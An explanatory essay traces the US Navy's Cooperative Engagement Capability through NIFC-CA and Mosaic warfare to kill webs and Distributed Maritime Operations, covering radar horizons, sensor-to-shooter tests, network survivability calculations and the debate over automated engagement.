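# From Cooperative Engagement Capability to Kill Webs and JADC2: Linking Any Sensor to the Best Shooter

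## What did Cooperative Engagement Capability allow ships to do?

Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a US Navy network that shares radar measurements among ships and aircraft, so that a ship can fire on a target that only another unit's radar has detected. Before CEC, a warship could generally use its missiles only against targets that its own radars could track. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) conceived the system in the early 1970s to defend groups of warships against aircraft and anti-ship missiles. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), written by the laboratory's staff, dates the first critical trial of a prototype at sea to 1990 and reports that in June 1994 one cruiser fired a missile and guided it with another cruiser's radar data. Later American programmes have pursued the same aim on a far larger scale. The most ambitious is Joint All-Domain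 Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's concept for linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services.

Military planners divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain. A 2002 briefing on naval fires to the National Defense Industrial Association lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These mean detecting an object, locating it, following it as it moves, choosing a weapon for it, firing, and checking the result. A ship fighting alone does all of this with its own radars, computers and launchers. With CEC, one ship or aircraft can find and track a target while another engages it.

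### The horizon

The Navy needed this because ships cannot see far. Radar energy travels in nearly straight lines while the surface of the sea curves away beneath it, and a radar cannot detect a target beyond its horizon unless the target is high enough to rise above it, as the Navy training text *Antenna Height And Speed* explains. The atmosphere helps a little by bending the beam downward. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as four-thirds of its true value, which is the convention in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar*. With that correction the formula comes down to:

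range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres

A missile skimming the waves at 5 m comes over the horizon of a radar antenna 16 m above the water at a distance of about 26 km. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship about 86 seconds later. Layton, an Australian defence analyst and air force reservist, gives similar figures for real weapons. He says a ship's radar picks up a subsonic sea-skimmer at around 15 to 20 miles, less than two minutes before impact, and a supersonic missile cuts the time to a minute or less. For comparison, the 2002 naval fires briefing set a requirement of 15 minutes for striking a time-sensitive target.

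A taller mast does not help much, because range grows only with the square root of height. Doubling the antenna height to 32 m would gain about 7 km, or 23 seconds of warning. For an aircraft at 7,600 m, the horizon against the same missile is more than 360 km away, a distance the missile would need about 20 minutes to cover. These figures are geometric limits, and actual radars often do worse, particularly near land, where clutter, mountains and cliffs hide low targets.

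The Navy's radar aircraft, the E-2 Hawkeye, carries no missiles, but the ships below it carry many. The difficulty was getting one radar's measurements into another ship's weapon system quickly and accurately enough to guide a missile.

### Finished tracks and raw measurements

Navies had exchanged data by radio for decades before CEC. According to Lee's history of fleet air defence, the Naval Tactical Data System and a radio link called Link 11 gave ships the rudiments of a coordinated defence in the early 1960s, although crews still did much of the coordinating by hand. Link 16 followed in the 1980s. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* describes such links as carrying information that the sending unit has already processed. For air defence, that information is mostly tracks.

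A track is a computed estimate of one object's position, speed and, where known, identity, which software updates as reports arrive. The software has to decide which radar detections from successive sweeps belong to the same object, a process that Bath, an APL engineer, describes as turning anonymous detections into tracks. Each ship does this with its own radars, from its own position. If it sends only the finished track, the receiving ship lacks most of the radar data behind it. Two ships may hold slightly different tracks on one aircraft and be unable to tell whether they are following one aircraft or two. Tracks also become outdated quickly. A missile flying at 300 m/s moves 3 km in ten seconds, and if it turns in that time, extrapolating from its old course gives the wrong position.

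CEC shares radar measurements of range, bearing, elevation and, where the radar provides it, Doppler, the frequency shift that reveals speed toward or away from the antenna. Every unit receives every other unit's measurements of a target and computes the track itself. Because all units run identical algorithms on the same data, they arrive at the same air picture, according to the U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021), a public fact file. No central computer holds a master copy of that picture. The software gives more weight to more accurate measurements. When one ship's radar loses the target because of a headland or jamming, the track continues using the other units' data.

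A Cooperative Engagement Processor on each unit handles the radar data of the whole group, which in the mid-1990s took 30 commercial microprocessors in a reinforced cabinet. A separate radio network, the Data Distribution System, must deliver measurements from miles away about as quickly and reliably as a cable from a radar a few feet away. It uses steerable antennas that point at one another in pairs on a shared schedule, and caesium clocks that agree to within microseconds. The first shipboard sets weighed about 9,000 lb, or four tonnes. Before any of the data are usable, the processor must also align remote measurements with the ship's own coordinates, a process the Navy calls gridlock, because a small error in the ships' measured orientation produces a large position error at long range.

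Sharing measurements also spreads errors. APL's engineers found that a rate of false tracks one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, so they had to add more filtering.

Cooperative Engagement Capability is meant to provide fire-control quality data, which is accurate and fresh enough to guide a weapon, not merely to warn of a target. Alexander (2018), in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a Navy programme briefing, says the network passes such data to the engaging weapon systems "when desired", which implies that much of the traffic serves only to build the picture. Wood, Garza and colleagues (2022), in *Common Message Sets Across Data Links*, warn that a track moved off its original link may lose most of its properties, and with them the fidelity that a weapon needs. The quality required depends on the missile, since one with its own radar in the nose can correct a larger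 error in the last seconds than one without.

### One engagement, followed through

The live trial took place near Puerto Rico. The Navy had fitted CEC to five ships in the battle group of the carrier USS *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. They included two cruisers, USS *Anzio* and USS *Cape St. George*, which carried Aegis, the Navy's main air-defence combat system. Target drones took off from Puerto Rico, flew east, then turned back toward the ships, dropping to wave-top height in most runs. In some runs, aircraft also jammed the ships' radars to hide the drones.

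An engagement of this kind begins when one ship's radar detects the drone. Its processor sends the measurements to the other units, and within moments each has a track on an object that its own radar may never have detected. The combat system on a second ship can then use the track as a cue. A radar normally needs several strong returns before it registers a detection, because otherwise it would fill the screen with false alarms. With the location supplied by the network, a modern phased-array radar can direct a single burst of full power at that spot and often acquire the target at once. If it does, the second ship fires on its own radar data, but earlier than it could have alone. Ships with the short-range Sea Sparrow missile fought this way in the trial.

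If the second ship's radar still can't find the target, the crew can "engage on remote", firing and guiding a weapon using another platform's sensor data. In the first such engagement, one Aegis cruiser ordered an attack on the target, and the other cruiser's radar immediately began updating the track more often. The firing ship launched a Standard Missile-2 and used the other cruiser's data to guide it in mid-flight. For the final approach, it used the same data to aim an illuminator, which reflects a radar beam off the target so that the missile can home on the reflection. Meanwhile, every unit could see who was firing at which targets.

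For that first shot, the testers used a relatively easy target, a drone at high altitude, and put the firing ship in a non-reporting mode to force it to depend on its partner. Much harder runs followed, and APL's staff wrote that missiles came within lethal distance in almost all cases. But they published no count of shots or hits, and the laboratory had both invented the system and led the testing. The trial is therefore better evidence that the method worked than of how often it would work in battle.

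Even with "engage on remote", ships faced a physical limit because an illuminator beam travels in a straight line. CEC could aim the illuminator for a ship whose radar was jammed, but the ship still needed a clear line to the target in the final part of the missile's flight. To hit a sea-skimmer beyond the horizon, the illuminator had to be higher up. The Navy planned a test in Hawaii for early 1996, with radars and an illuminator on a mountain standing in for an aircraft. It later used missiles with their own active radar to get around the limit in Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air (NIFC-CA), a project that joined existing sensors, networks and missiles to hit air targets beyond the horizon.

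The horizon also limits the network. According to *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, a report for fiscal year 2024 by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), units exchange data only within line of sight. By the formula above, two antennas 16 m high lose line of sight at about 33 km. Ships farther apart need a relay, which the E-2 provides in addition to detecting targets beyond the ships' radar horizon.

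Separating sensor and weapon gives a fleet several benefits besides extra range. Young (2005), a paper on integrated fire control, lists earlier launch decisions, the choice of the best-placed shooter, better intercept geometry and fewer shots wasted on a target that someone else is already engaging. The 1994 ships could see one another's engagements, but they did not yet have software to recommend which ship should fire.

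CEC did less to identify targets than to track them. The network shares replies to Identification Friend or Foe, a radio interrogation that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and applies common rules about speed, borders and air routes. But an aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily an enemy. Conrad Grant, who had managed the programme at APL, acknowledged in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (2002) that operators had to infer the identity of many threat aircraft from suspicious behaviour and the lack of a friendly identification. A shared track can therefore locate a target precisely enough to hit it but misidentify it on every ship at once.

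Independent tests of the older versions of CEC were favourable, but there is little test data on the newest. After trials in 2001, which included a four-hour stress test with 11 units and 800 to 1,000 tracks, the Navy's own operational testers judged the shipboard system effective and suitable. Grant called this verdict unusual because it had no conditions attached. In 2016 the test office saw preliminary signs that the same was true of a later Aegis version. In its 2024 report, the office had too little data to judge CEC on the newest carriers, destroyers and Aegis ships. In one test a supporting unit's equipment failed, and the testers could not evaluate the distribution of data, one of the main things they had planned to measure. CEC has still become ordinary equipment, and was on more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units according to a 2018 note to Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs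 in Sensor Networking*.

### Who decides to fire

CEC let a ship fire using another ship's radar data, but the firing ship still decided whether to fire. No ship needed an extra operator, and APL's staff described remote engagement as essentially transparent to the operators, meaning they worked at the same consoles in much the same way whether the track came from their own radar or another ship's.

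How much those operators decide depends on the combat system and how they have set it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, while with a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of these human-on-the-loop weapons as selecting targets and delivering force "under the oversight of a human operator who can override" them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the two arrangements semi-autonomous and supervised autonomous. Scharre cautions that a right to intervene is worth little if the machine acts much faster than the person can react, a concern that applies with some force to an 86-second engagement.

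Aegis could work in either way well before CEC went to sea. The Navy first deployed it in 1983, aboard the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga* (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). A Navy training manual, *Fire Control Systems*, describes it as the service's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. Crews control this through "doctrine statements", rules entered beforehand that define automatic actions for any target meeting set conditions. A crew might, for instance, define a zone, a speed and a direction of approach, and let the system react to any target that fits. Once a rule is active, the crew need not choose the particular target.

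In Scharre's vocabulary, this is rule-based automation. Unlike most of what is now called AI, it does not learn from data. It can still be hard to predict, because large sets of rules can interact in ways their designers did not foresee. But a ship's crew could delegate the decision to fire to software in the 1980s, and the network that arrived a decade later supplied that software with targets from other ships' radars.

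## How did a naval air-defense network become a model for other forces?

CEC influenced later American programmes in two ways. In the late 1990s, defence theorists cited it as evidence that networks could change warfare in general. Meanwhile, Navy engineers built a larger project, NIFC-CA, around CEC, and the Pentagon's research agency later used that project as the starting point for its own plans. But the Navy did not invent the idea of linking distant sensors to weapons, and other forces adopted it through older projects unrelated to CEC.

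### A theory built partly on CEC

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a civilian adviser to the Joint Staff, brought the term "network-centric warfare" to a wide military readership in a 1998 article in the Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*. They described a fighting force as a set of grids. A sensor grid combines data from the radars and other sensors of many platforms into one picture, an engagement grid joins the weapons that act on that picture, and an underlying computing and communications network carries the data. CEC was their example from air defence. Its sensor grid produced the shared track, and its engagement grid consisted of ships that could fire on it. Described this way, the arrangement did not depend on having ships as platforms or aircraft as targets, so an army could use it too.

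Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed the argument, with Cebrowski's help, in *Network Centric Warfare*, a 1999 book from a Pentagon research programme. They define the concept as one that increases combat power "by networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters". The gains they expected included shared awareness, faster command and "self-synchronization", in which units with the same picture can coordinate without waiting for orders. They use CEC to illustrate how a network forms a composite track of an object in the air, then discuss sensor networks that follow moving targets on the ground. They also treat cooperative engagement and firing beyond the line of sight as general methods of fighting.

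The book drew much of its case from business, including retailing and online share trading, and from Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows roughly with the square of the number of its users. CEC was a military example, but a narrow one, because it joins a fairly small number of radars that measure the same few quantities. An army's sensors and targets are far more varied.

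The authors acknowledged that they could prove little. They called network-centric warfare "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality", and wrote that nobody knew whether it would make American forces less vulnerable. They also warned that installing a network would achieve little unless doctrine, organisation and command changed with it. CEC had required much less change because its operators' work stayed almost the same.

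### A mountain in place of an aircraft

Even with CEC, a ship could not illuminate a target below its own horizon. According to *Mountain Top*, a 1997 account from APL by Zinger and Krill, engineers had been looking for a way around this since the mid-1970s. Their idea, called "forward pass", was for an aircraft to help a ship's missile through the part of its flight that the ship could not see. In the earliest version, an F-14 fighter illuminated the target. A few years later, planners wanted an aircraft to take over the guidance of a long-range missile so that it could hit Soviet bombers before they launched their own missiles. In the late 1980s, they considered an airship above 10,000 ft carrying both a radar and an illuminator.

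In 1993 senior Navy and Pentagon officials decided the idea deserved a demonstration. The available fire-control radars and illuminators were too heavy for an aircraft, so the engineers put them at an abandoned NASA station 3,800 ft (1,160 m) up a mountain on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. At that height, the horizon formula gives a range of about 150 km against a missile 5 m above the sea. The team installed an experimental search radar with a prototype antenna for a future E-2, a fire-control radar and illuminator of a type that older missile ships carried, and a set of CEC equipment. The cruiser USS *Lake Erie* carried another set.

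For each shot, a drone flew out to sea, turned back and descended to low altitude. On the first run it went out 80 nautical miles (about 150 km). The search radar on the mountain detected the drone, and the CEC units on the mountain and the ship each computed its track. When the ship ordered an engagement, CEC cued the mountain's fire-control radar to acquire the target. The ship launched a Standard Missile-2 and guided it with data from the mountain, and the mountain's illuminator lit the target for the final approach. The first missile hit the drone directly. Zinger and Krill call this the first engagement of a low-altitude target beyond the firing ship's horizon.

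On a later run, the fire-control radar could not acquire the drone because reflections from the sea had weakened the signal at that range. The CEC unit on the mountain alerted the ship that the data were unavailable. By the time an operator ordered the engagement again, the drone had flown out of the weak zone, and the missile hit it.

The engineers had prepared carefully and predicted that fade. The work took 30 months and included a new filter for the missile's seeker, because an illuminator pointing down from a mountain produces much stronger reflections from the sea than one on a ship. In *SMDC History*, Army historian Lang (2018) puts the intercepts at more than three times the usual range and counts four missiles and four kills. A Los Angeles Times report from the time, *Navy Displays Potential to Hit Cruise Missiles*, gives the same count, while Zinger and Krill describe three intercepts.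 Every shot succeeded by either count, but the targets were subsonic drones on planned courses.

CEC data also reached the Army at Mountain Top. A Patriot air-defence battery received CEC tracks over Link 16 after a workstation translated them into that link's format. The Army was not ready to fire missiles, so the battery used the tracks to point a prototype missile seeker mounted under a C-130 transport aircraft, while a computer simulated the missile's flight. Lang reports 101 successes in 112 of these tests and virtual engagements, with two failures and nine runs that did not count. In later joint exercises, the Marine Corps used a Hawk missile system modified to accept fire-control cues from CEC. These are the clearest early cases of influence on other forces, because the Army and Marine Corps were using the Navy's network rather than just a similar idea.

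### Three kill chains

On 11 January 1996, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Paul Kaminski, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Owens, issued a letter ordering work on defence against cruise missiles that fly over land, where hills as well as the horizon can hide them. Navy engineers give this date in *Combat Systems Engineering & Integration* (2013), a collection from the Naval Sea Systems Command. The letter came more than a week before the Navy's firings in Hawaii, which Lang dates to 20 and 21 January.

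CEC made Mountain Top possible. Lang dates Mountain Top to 1996, and the Navy had already used CEC in the firings near Puerto Rico in 1994. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) traces CEC to a fleet air-defence programme that began in 1977. *Distributed Kill Chains* (O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, 2021), a RAND Corporation study and the fullest account of what followed, cites Lang for the date of Mountain Top but gives it as January 1994, and describes the CEC acquisition programme as a result of Mountain Top's success.

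The 1996 letter gave several separate programmes a common aim. It covered an Army radar on a tethered balloon (later named JLENS), improvements to the Navy's E-2 and the Air Force's E-3 radar aircraft, and better missile seekers. In October 2002, the Navy reorganised the effort as NIFC-CA. The Navy added crewed fighters and anti-ship missiles beyond the horizon to the list of targets, and set up a project office to join the parts. The project eventually defined three kill chains, which O'Donoughue and colleagues describe as follows.

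| Kill chain | Remote sensors | Network | Weapon control | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the sea | E-2D aircraft, JLENS balloon | CEC | Aegis | SM-6 |
| From the air | E-2D, F/A-18E/F fighters | Link 16 | F/A-18E/F | AMRAAM |
| From the land | E-2D, JLENS, two Marine Corps ground radars | Composite Tracking Network | Marine Corps command system | Not yet chosen |

The Marine Corps' Composite Tracking Network is CEC equipment on vehicles, so the chains from the sea and the land both come directly from the Navy's system. The chain from the air passes data to fighters over Link 16 instead of CEC, so even within NIFC-CA the Navy sometimes pursued CEC's purpose by a different method.

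The sea-based kill chain came first and was the hardest to build. Engineers had designed Aegis in the 1970s as a self-contained system in which the ship's own radar, computers and illuminators controlled the missile all the way to the target. NIFC-CA had to divide that work among equipment from independent programmes. Aegis controls the SM-6 missile until it drops below the horizon, and the missile then finds the target with its own active radar.

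The remote data had to be accurate enough for the missile's radar to find the target, because that radar can search only a limited area. A team of government and industry engineers calculated the largest position error that remote sensors could make while still leaving the target inside that area. They then divided the work between Aegis and CEC. Aegis specifies the quality of data it needs for a particular engagement, and CEC searches for sensors that can supply it. NAVSEA's engineers describe this design as "sensor agnostic" because Aegis needs only a measure of the track's current quality, not the type of radar producing it. The engineers worked out this division for one class of target and one missile, and later plans to let any sensor serve any shooter depend on much the same division.

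A joint Army-Navy test at White Sands, New Mexico, in September 2011 combined this new Aegis version with CEC, SM-6 and JLENS. O'Donoughue and colleagues call it the first over-the-horizon Aegis shot to use data from a non-naval elevated sensor. In another test there, an unmodified Marine Corps F-35B fighter detected a target and sent the data over its own link to a ground station. The station passed the data to a land-based copy of a ship's launch system, which hit the target with an SM-6. Their RAND report dates this second test to September 2012, but the Navy announced it in September 2016. The later date fits a USNI News (2016) report on a conference in May of that year, where Rear Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the Navy's combat-system programmes, was still discussing how to use the F-35 as a sensor.

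### Why the project survived

In 2015 one of the JLENS balloons broke loose and dragged its cable across Maryland and Pennsylvania. The Army suspended the programme, and Congress later cut its budget from $45 million to $2.5 million. NIFC-CA continued without JLENS, one of the five programmes its from-the-sea chain had relied on.

O'Donoughue and colleagues attribute this largely to the way the Navy organised NIFC-CA. It was an integration project and bought no hardware. The Aegis, CEC, SM-6 and E-2D programmes paid for their own equipment, at a combined cost of more than $1 billion a year in procurement and hundreds of millions in research. NIFC-CA spent about $35 million a year on making the parts work together, though budget figures suggest it spent less in some years, since it received only about $25 million in each of 2017 and 2018. It also had no formal programme requirements, so losing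 a major component would not have led to the breach and review that a formal acquisition programme would probably have faced.

That explanation is only partly convincing, because the E-2D could also replace the balloon, detecting and tracking the same targets from a different position. The RAND report acknowledges this and adds that losing SM-6 or CEC would have been far worse and might have ended the project. The loose organisation spared NIFC-CA a bureaucratic crisis, but it could still track targets over the horizon because it had the E-2D.

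The arrangement also had drawbacks. The project could move no faster than the programmes it depended on. The Navy first fielded the chain from the sea in March 2015, 13 years after the reorganisation, with the carrier group of USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. NIFC-CA also had no master test plan of its own. Operational testers called this a serious deficiency, because without tests in realistic combat conditions they could hardly judge whether the whole chain was effective. Some suspected that the managers were free to drop any requirement that proved too difficult. The eventual compromise was to add NIFC-CA firings to the test plans of the component programmes.

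The Pentagon's acquisition office regarded NIFC-CA as a pilot for later projects of this kind, according to NAVSEA's engineers. They class it as an "acknowledged" system of systems, which has agreed goals and a manager, but the manager has no authority over the budgets and schedules of its parts. They contrast it with the Missile Defense Agency, which has a mandate to manage all the components of missile defence as a whole. Cooperation between the services usually looks more like NIFC-CA, so the way it was managed is at least as relevant to them as its radars.

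### From the kill chain to Mosaic warfare

By 2016 Navy leaders were talking about extending the approach to other kinds of combat. Rear Admiral Mike Manazir, who had just taken charge of requirements for ships, submarines and aircraft, asked at the May conference, "How do I turn a kill chain into a kill web?" Surface ships had one chain for attacking other ships, he said, and submarines had another. He wanted to connect all their sensors and shooters so that the force could share data across domains in real time.

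USNI News described NIFC-CA as the more mature of the Navy's networks. A newer one, for attacking ships, distributed target data to weapons launched from aircraft, ships and submarines. Because ships move slowly, it could accept less accurate tracks and therefore draw on more sensors. A network for undersea targets was at an early stage. Hill said the Navy had begun with NIFC-CA and would keep exploring variants of it, though every design he looked at had too few sensors. Manazir also suggested that machines observe and make sense of the situation while people decide and act.

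The link between NIFC-CA and the Navy's kill web is therefore on record. So is a link to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology. In 2018 Timothy Grayson, who headed its Strategic Technology Office, presented a path of development in four stages, which O'Donoughue and colleagues reproduce:

- **Distributed kill chain.** Engineers connect existing systems by hand. This extends range and creates more opportunities to fire, but the result is static, slow to build and hard to enlarge. NIFC-CA is the example.
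- **System of systems.** Engineers prepare equipment in advance for several battle configurations, as in a DARPA programme called SoSITE. Each configuration is still fixed.
- **Adaptive kill web.** Before a mission, users choose from a list of predefined combinations with some help from software.
- **Mosaic warfare.** Forces put together new combinations during a campaign, using many platforms like the tiles of a mosaic. Human decision-makers limit how far this can grow.

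Grayson had no existing system to show as an example of the adaptive kill web or Mosaic warfare. He used NIFC-CA to illustrate both what DARPA hoped to build on and what it hoped to leave behind. Navy engineers had carefully defined and tested each route from a particular sensor to a particular missile. In Mosaic warfare, every step would have several options, some of which would not yet exist when the designers began.

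For this reason O'Donoughue and colleagues, whose study DARPA had commissioned, doubted that copying NIFC-CA wholesale would achieve the agency's goals. They recommended copying its management methods instead, such as agreeing on a common data format early, starting with a few example chains, using existing programmes' test events, and learning from failed tests. They had chosen NIFC-CA from seven candidates, partly because it resembled Mosaic warfare and partly because data on it were available. The resemblance is weak evidence that Mosaic warfare was derived from NIFC-CA, since the study's other case, the human immune system, also spreads its defences over many specialised parts.

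### Older lines of descent

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, before CEC had gone to sea, Soviet military theorists were writing about the "reconnaissance-strike complex". It would join sensors, command posts and long-range precision weapons so closely that forces could attack a target deep behind the front soon after finding it. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was the best-known advocate of this kind of warfare. Analysts in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment studied these writings and drew on them in the early 1990s to predict a "revolution in military affairs". American officers could therefore read a general theory of linked sensors and weapons several years before Cebrowski and Garstka published theirs.

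The Soviet theorists were watching an American project, Assault Breaker, which DARPA had started in 1978 to stop Warsaw Pact tank formations before they reached the front. The plan was for an airborne radar to find the tanks, a ground station to process the data, and missiles to release guided anti-tank munitions above the tanks. The programme ended after tests in 1982 without producing a complete weapon system, but its radar work contributed to JSTARS, an aircraft that tracked Iraqi vehicles in the 1991 Gulf War.

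The Air Force wanted a faster kill chain because its pilots had struggled in the 1991 Gulf War to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, which could fire and drive away before an aircraft arrived. The service spent the following years trying to shorten the time between detecting such "time-sensitive" targets and striking them. Much of the delay came from the people, often in different headquarters, who had to identify the target, approve the attack and redirect an aircraft.

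CEC solved a measurement problem for a group of ships that already shared a commander and a purpose. JADC2 also has to deal with vehicles on land and with commanders from several services. CEC offers little guidance on either, and Assault Breaker and Air Force targeting are closer precedents. *Systems-of-Systems Network Engineering*, a later APL paper by Bath and Miller, describes integrated fire control as a network of ships, aircraft and ground-based weapons, but its targets are still air and missile threats.

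Ships could fire missiles using another ship's data before CEC. Lee and colleagues describe a tactic from the 1980s for ambushing Soviet bombers. A ship sailed well ahead of the main group with its radars silent, except for a burst of less than a minute to align its position with a reference ship. It then launched Standard Missiles at targets that another ship, usually an Aegis cruiser, was reporting over Link 11, and turned on its own fire-control radar only for the last part of each missile's flight. They call this the first type of cooperative engagement and say all deployed battle groups practised it late in the Cold War. CEC went further by allowing a ship to complete an engagement without ever detecting the target itself.

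Ordinary data links continued to develop alongside CEC. Link 16 spread through the American services and allied forces, which can use it to pass target data between platforms without CEC equipment.

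## How do kill webs and Distributed Maritime Operations differ from a kill chain?

In a fixed kill chain, one sensor finds the target, one headquarters assigns the weapon and one ship or aircraft fires it. If any one of them is lost, the attack fails. In a kill web, which Rear Admiral Manazir wanted for the Navy in 2016, the force has several interchangeable sensors, control nodes and shooters, so if it loses one it can use another. The Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, adds that an opponent will find it harder to predict which path through the web an attack will take.

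Distributed Maritime Operations (DMO) is the US Navy and Marine Corps concept of fighting with dispersed, networked forces that combine their fires. It requires something like a kill web, because ships hundreds of miles apart can attack together only if they share targeting data.

### Twenty-four chains from nine nodes

Mathematically, a kill web is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Suppose a small force has three sensors (an E-2, a destroyer's radar and a satellite), two control nodes (headquarters) and four shooters (two destroyers, a submarine and a bomber). A sensor finds, fixes and tracks the target, a control node decides to attack it and chooses the weapon, a shooter engages, and a sensor checks the result. If every sensor can pass data to both control nodes, and both can pass orders to every shooter, the force has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible chains.

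Now suppose that each node survives the opening of a war with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A fixed chain needs all three of its nodes, so it works with probability 0.7³, or 34%. The web works as long as at least one node of each kind survives:

(1 − 0.3³) × (1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.3⁴) = 0.973 × 0.91 × 0.992 ≈ 0.88

If the force had 24 entirely separate chains, at least one would almost certainly survive. The web is less safe than that because its 24 chains share nine nodes, and half the chains run through each control node. The chance of losing both control nodes is 9%, which accounts for most of the web's 12% chance of failure. A fifth shooter would add six chains but barely reduce the chance of failure, while a third control node would reduce it substantially.

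The web's 88% chance of success depends on its links always working. If they all run over one network that is up 70% of the time, that chance falls to 0.7 × 0.88, or about 61%. Adding sensors and shooters could never raise it above 70%, but a second, independent network would recover much of the loss.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one chain works |
|---|---|
| One fixed chain | 34% |
| Web of 3 sensors, 2 control nodes and 4 shooters | 88% |
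| The same web with a fifth shooter | 88% |
| The same web with a third control node | 94% |
| The original web on one network that is up 70% of the time | 61% |
| The original web on two such networks, independent of each other | 80% |

The 0.7 is only an illustration, and few real forces could use all 24 chains because some shooters would be out of range or out of missiles. A fixed chain needs two kinds of connection, from sensor to control node and from control node to shooter, while this web needs 14 separate links. The Navy took 13 years after reorganising NIFC-CA to field its first chain.

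### How an opponent would attack the web

The calculation treats losses as random, but an opponent chooses its targets. Of the 36 ways to remove two of the nine nodes, only the loss of both control nodes breaks the web, so an opponent striking two nodes at random would have a 1 in 36 chance of breaking it. An opponent that knew where the control nodes were would need to destroy only those two. If the force relied on a single network, the opponent could attack that network without destroying any nodes.

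Harrison (2021), in *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a hypothetical missile attack on American forces. Before launching, the attacker could dazzle the infrared sensors on warning satellites with lasers, and jam or deceive radars and radios. It could also manoeuvre its own satellites close to American ones to jam or strike them. Cyberattacks could disrupt command sites, ground networks and satellite ground stations. Fighters and surface-to-air missiles could threaten American drones, relay aircraft and tankers. Harrison expects such attacks to have significant effects even if they only partly succeed.

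The nine-node graph does not include tankers. If the E-2 and the bomber both need fuel from the same tanker, shooting it down removes a sensor and a shooter together. Satellite navigation, shared software and a common supply base can create the same hidden dependence. The number of links in a diagram is therefore a poor measure of how well a force would survive.

Uncrewed vessels add nodes to a kill web, but they may depend on the ship that controls them. A drone boat that only one destroyer can command is not an independent shooter. In October 2026 an American carrier group sailed with an uncrewed surface vessel, a first for the Navy, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, which asks what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

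Opponents can also use the network's transmissions to find its members. Harrison recounts several cases from Chris Brose's book *The Kill Chain* in which Russian forces in Ukraine in 2014 jammed the control links of Ukrainian drones and fired on units that used their radios. In one case, they telephoned a Ukrainian commander's mother and told her he was badly hurt. When she called his mobile phone, they located the signal and killed him with rockets. A ship faces the same danger whenever it transmits, so it must often choose between contributing to the shared picture and staying hidden.

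Harrison's remedies include radio and laser links that are hard for an opponent to detect, several kinds of sensor, and more than one route for every message. He also wants networks that degrade gracefully, splitting into smaller networks under attack and reconnecting when they can. His example of graceful degradation is GPS, which needs 24 satellites for continuous worldwide coverage but usually has 30 to 32. A kill web can split only if each part keeps a sensor, a control node and a shooter. The example kill web has two control nodes, so it could split into at most two working parts.

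### From distributed lethality to DMO

In January 2015, Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden and two other surface-warfare admirals proposed "distributed lethality" in *Proceedings*. The Navy had long used its cruisers and destroyers mainly to protect aircraft carriers. The admirals wanted to put more offensive weapons on more ships and send those ships out in small groups, so that an opponent would have to worry about all of them.

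DMO extended this from groups of surface ships to whole fleets, including submarines, aircraft and Marines ashore. The Navy first presented it widely in *A Design for Maintaining Maritime Superiority, Version 2.0*, which Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, issued in December 2018. Captain Tom Clarity, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, traces the concept to distributed lethality and network-centric warfare, a theory that CEC had been used to illustrate.

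The main reason for dispersal is China's large arsenal of anti-ship missiles and the sensors that direct them. A carrier group sailing together has strong defences but is an obvious target. When the ships spread out, the opponent has to watch more of them and work out which ones matter, and each hit destroys a smaller share of the fleet's weapons. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that dispersal spreads vulnerability as well as firepower, and that the system's effectiveness still depends on its connections.

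Dispersal has a limit. In the Atlantic Council paper *Distributed Maritime Operations*, naval analyst Filipoff (2024) places a distributed force between one that is too concentrated and one that is stretched thin. Ships are too far apart when they can no longer support one another or hit the same target. The limit therefore depends on their weapons, and ships with Tomahawk missiles can spread much farther than ships with the shorter-range Harpoon. Filipoff also distinguishes DMO from the Navy's practice in recent decades of scattering ships on unrelated, mostly low-risk missions. Under DMO, dispersed ships fight under one fleet commander with a common purpose.

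The other two aims are massed fires and faster decisions. Admiral Michael Gilday, who succeeded Richardson, told Congress in 2021 that submarines, aircraft and ships would launch massed volleys of networked weapons to overwhelm an opponent's defences. The Navy relies on Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters from which fleet commanders direct their forces, to coordinate these volleys. ExecutiveBiz's *Why the Navy Wants AI & Other Advanced Tech in MOCs* counts ten of these centres and quotes Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, who expects an opponent to try to interrupt the flow of data from sensors to decision-makers and on to shooters. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who is responsible for staffing and training the centres, said in April 2026 that AI there would anticipate an opponent's actions and recommend courses of action (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers,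 admiral says*). Project Overmatch, the Navy's contribution to JADC2, is meant to connect the sensors, decision-makers and shooters.

These centres are the control nodes of a real kill web, and ten is few for a worldwide navy, particularly since each fleet depends mainly on its own. Filipoff recommends putting more of them on ships and in temporary bases. He also wants E-2s, F-35s and P-8 patrol aircraft to take over some of their work when an opponent disrupts the network. The example web also supports adding control nodes, because a third one helped it far more than a fifth shooter.

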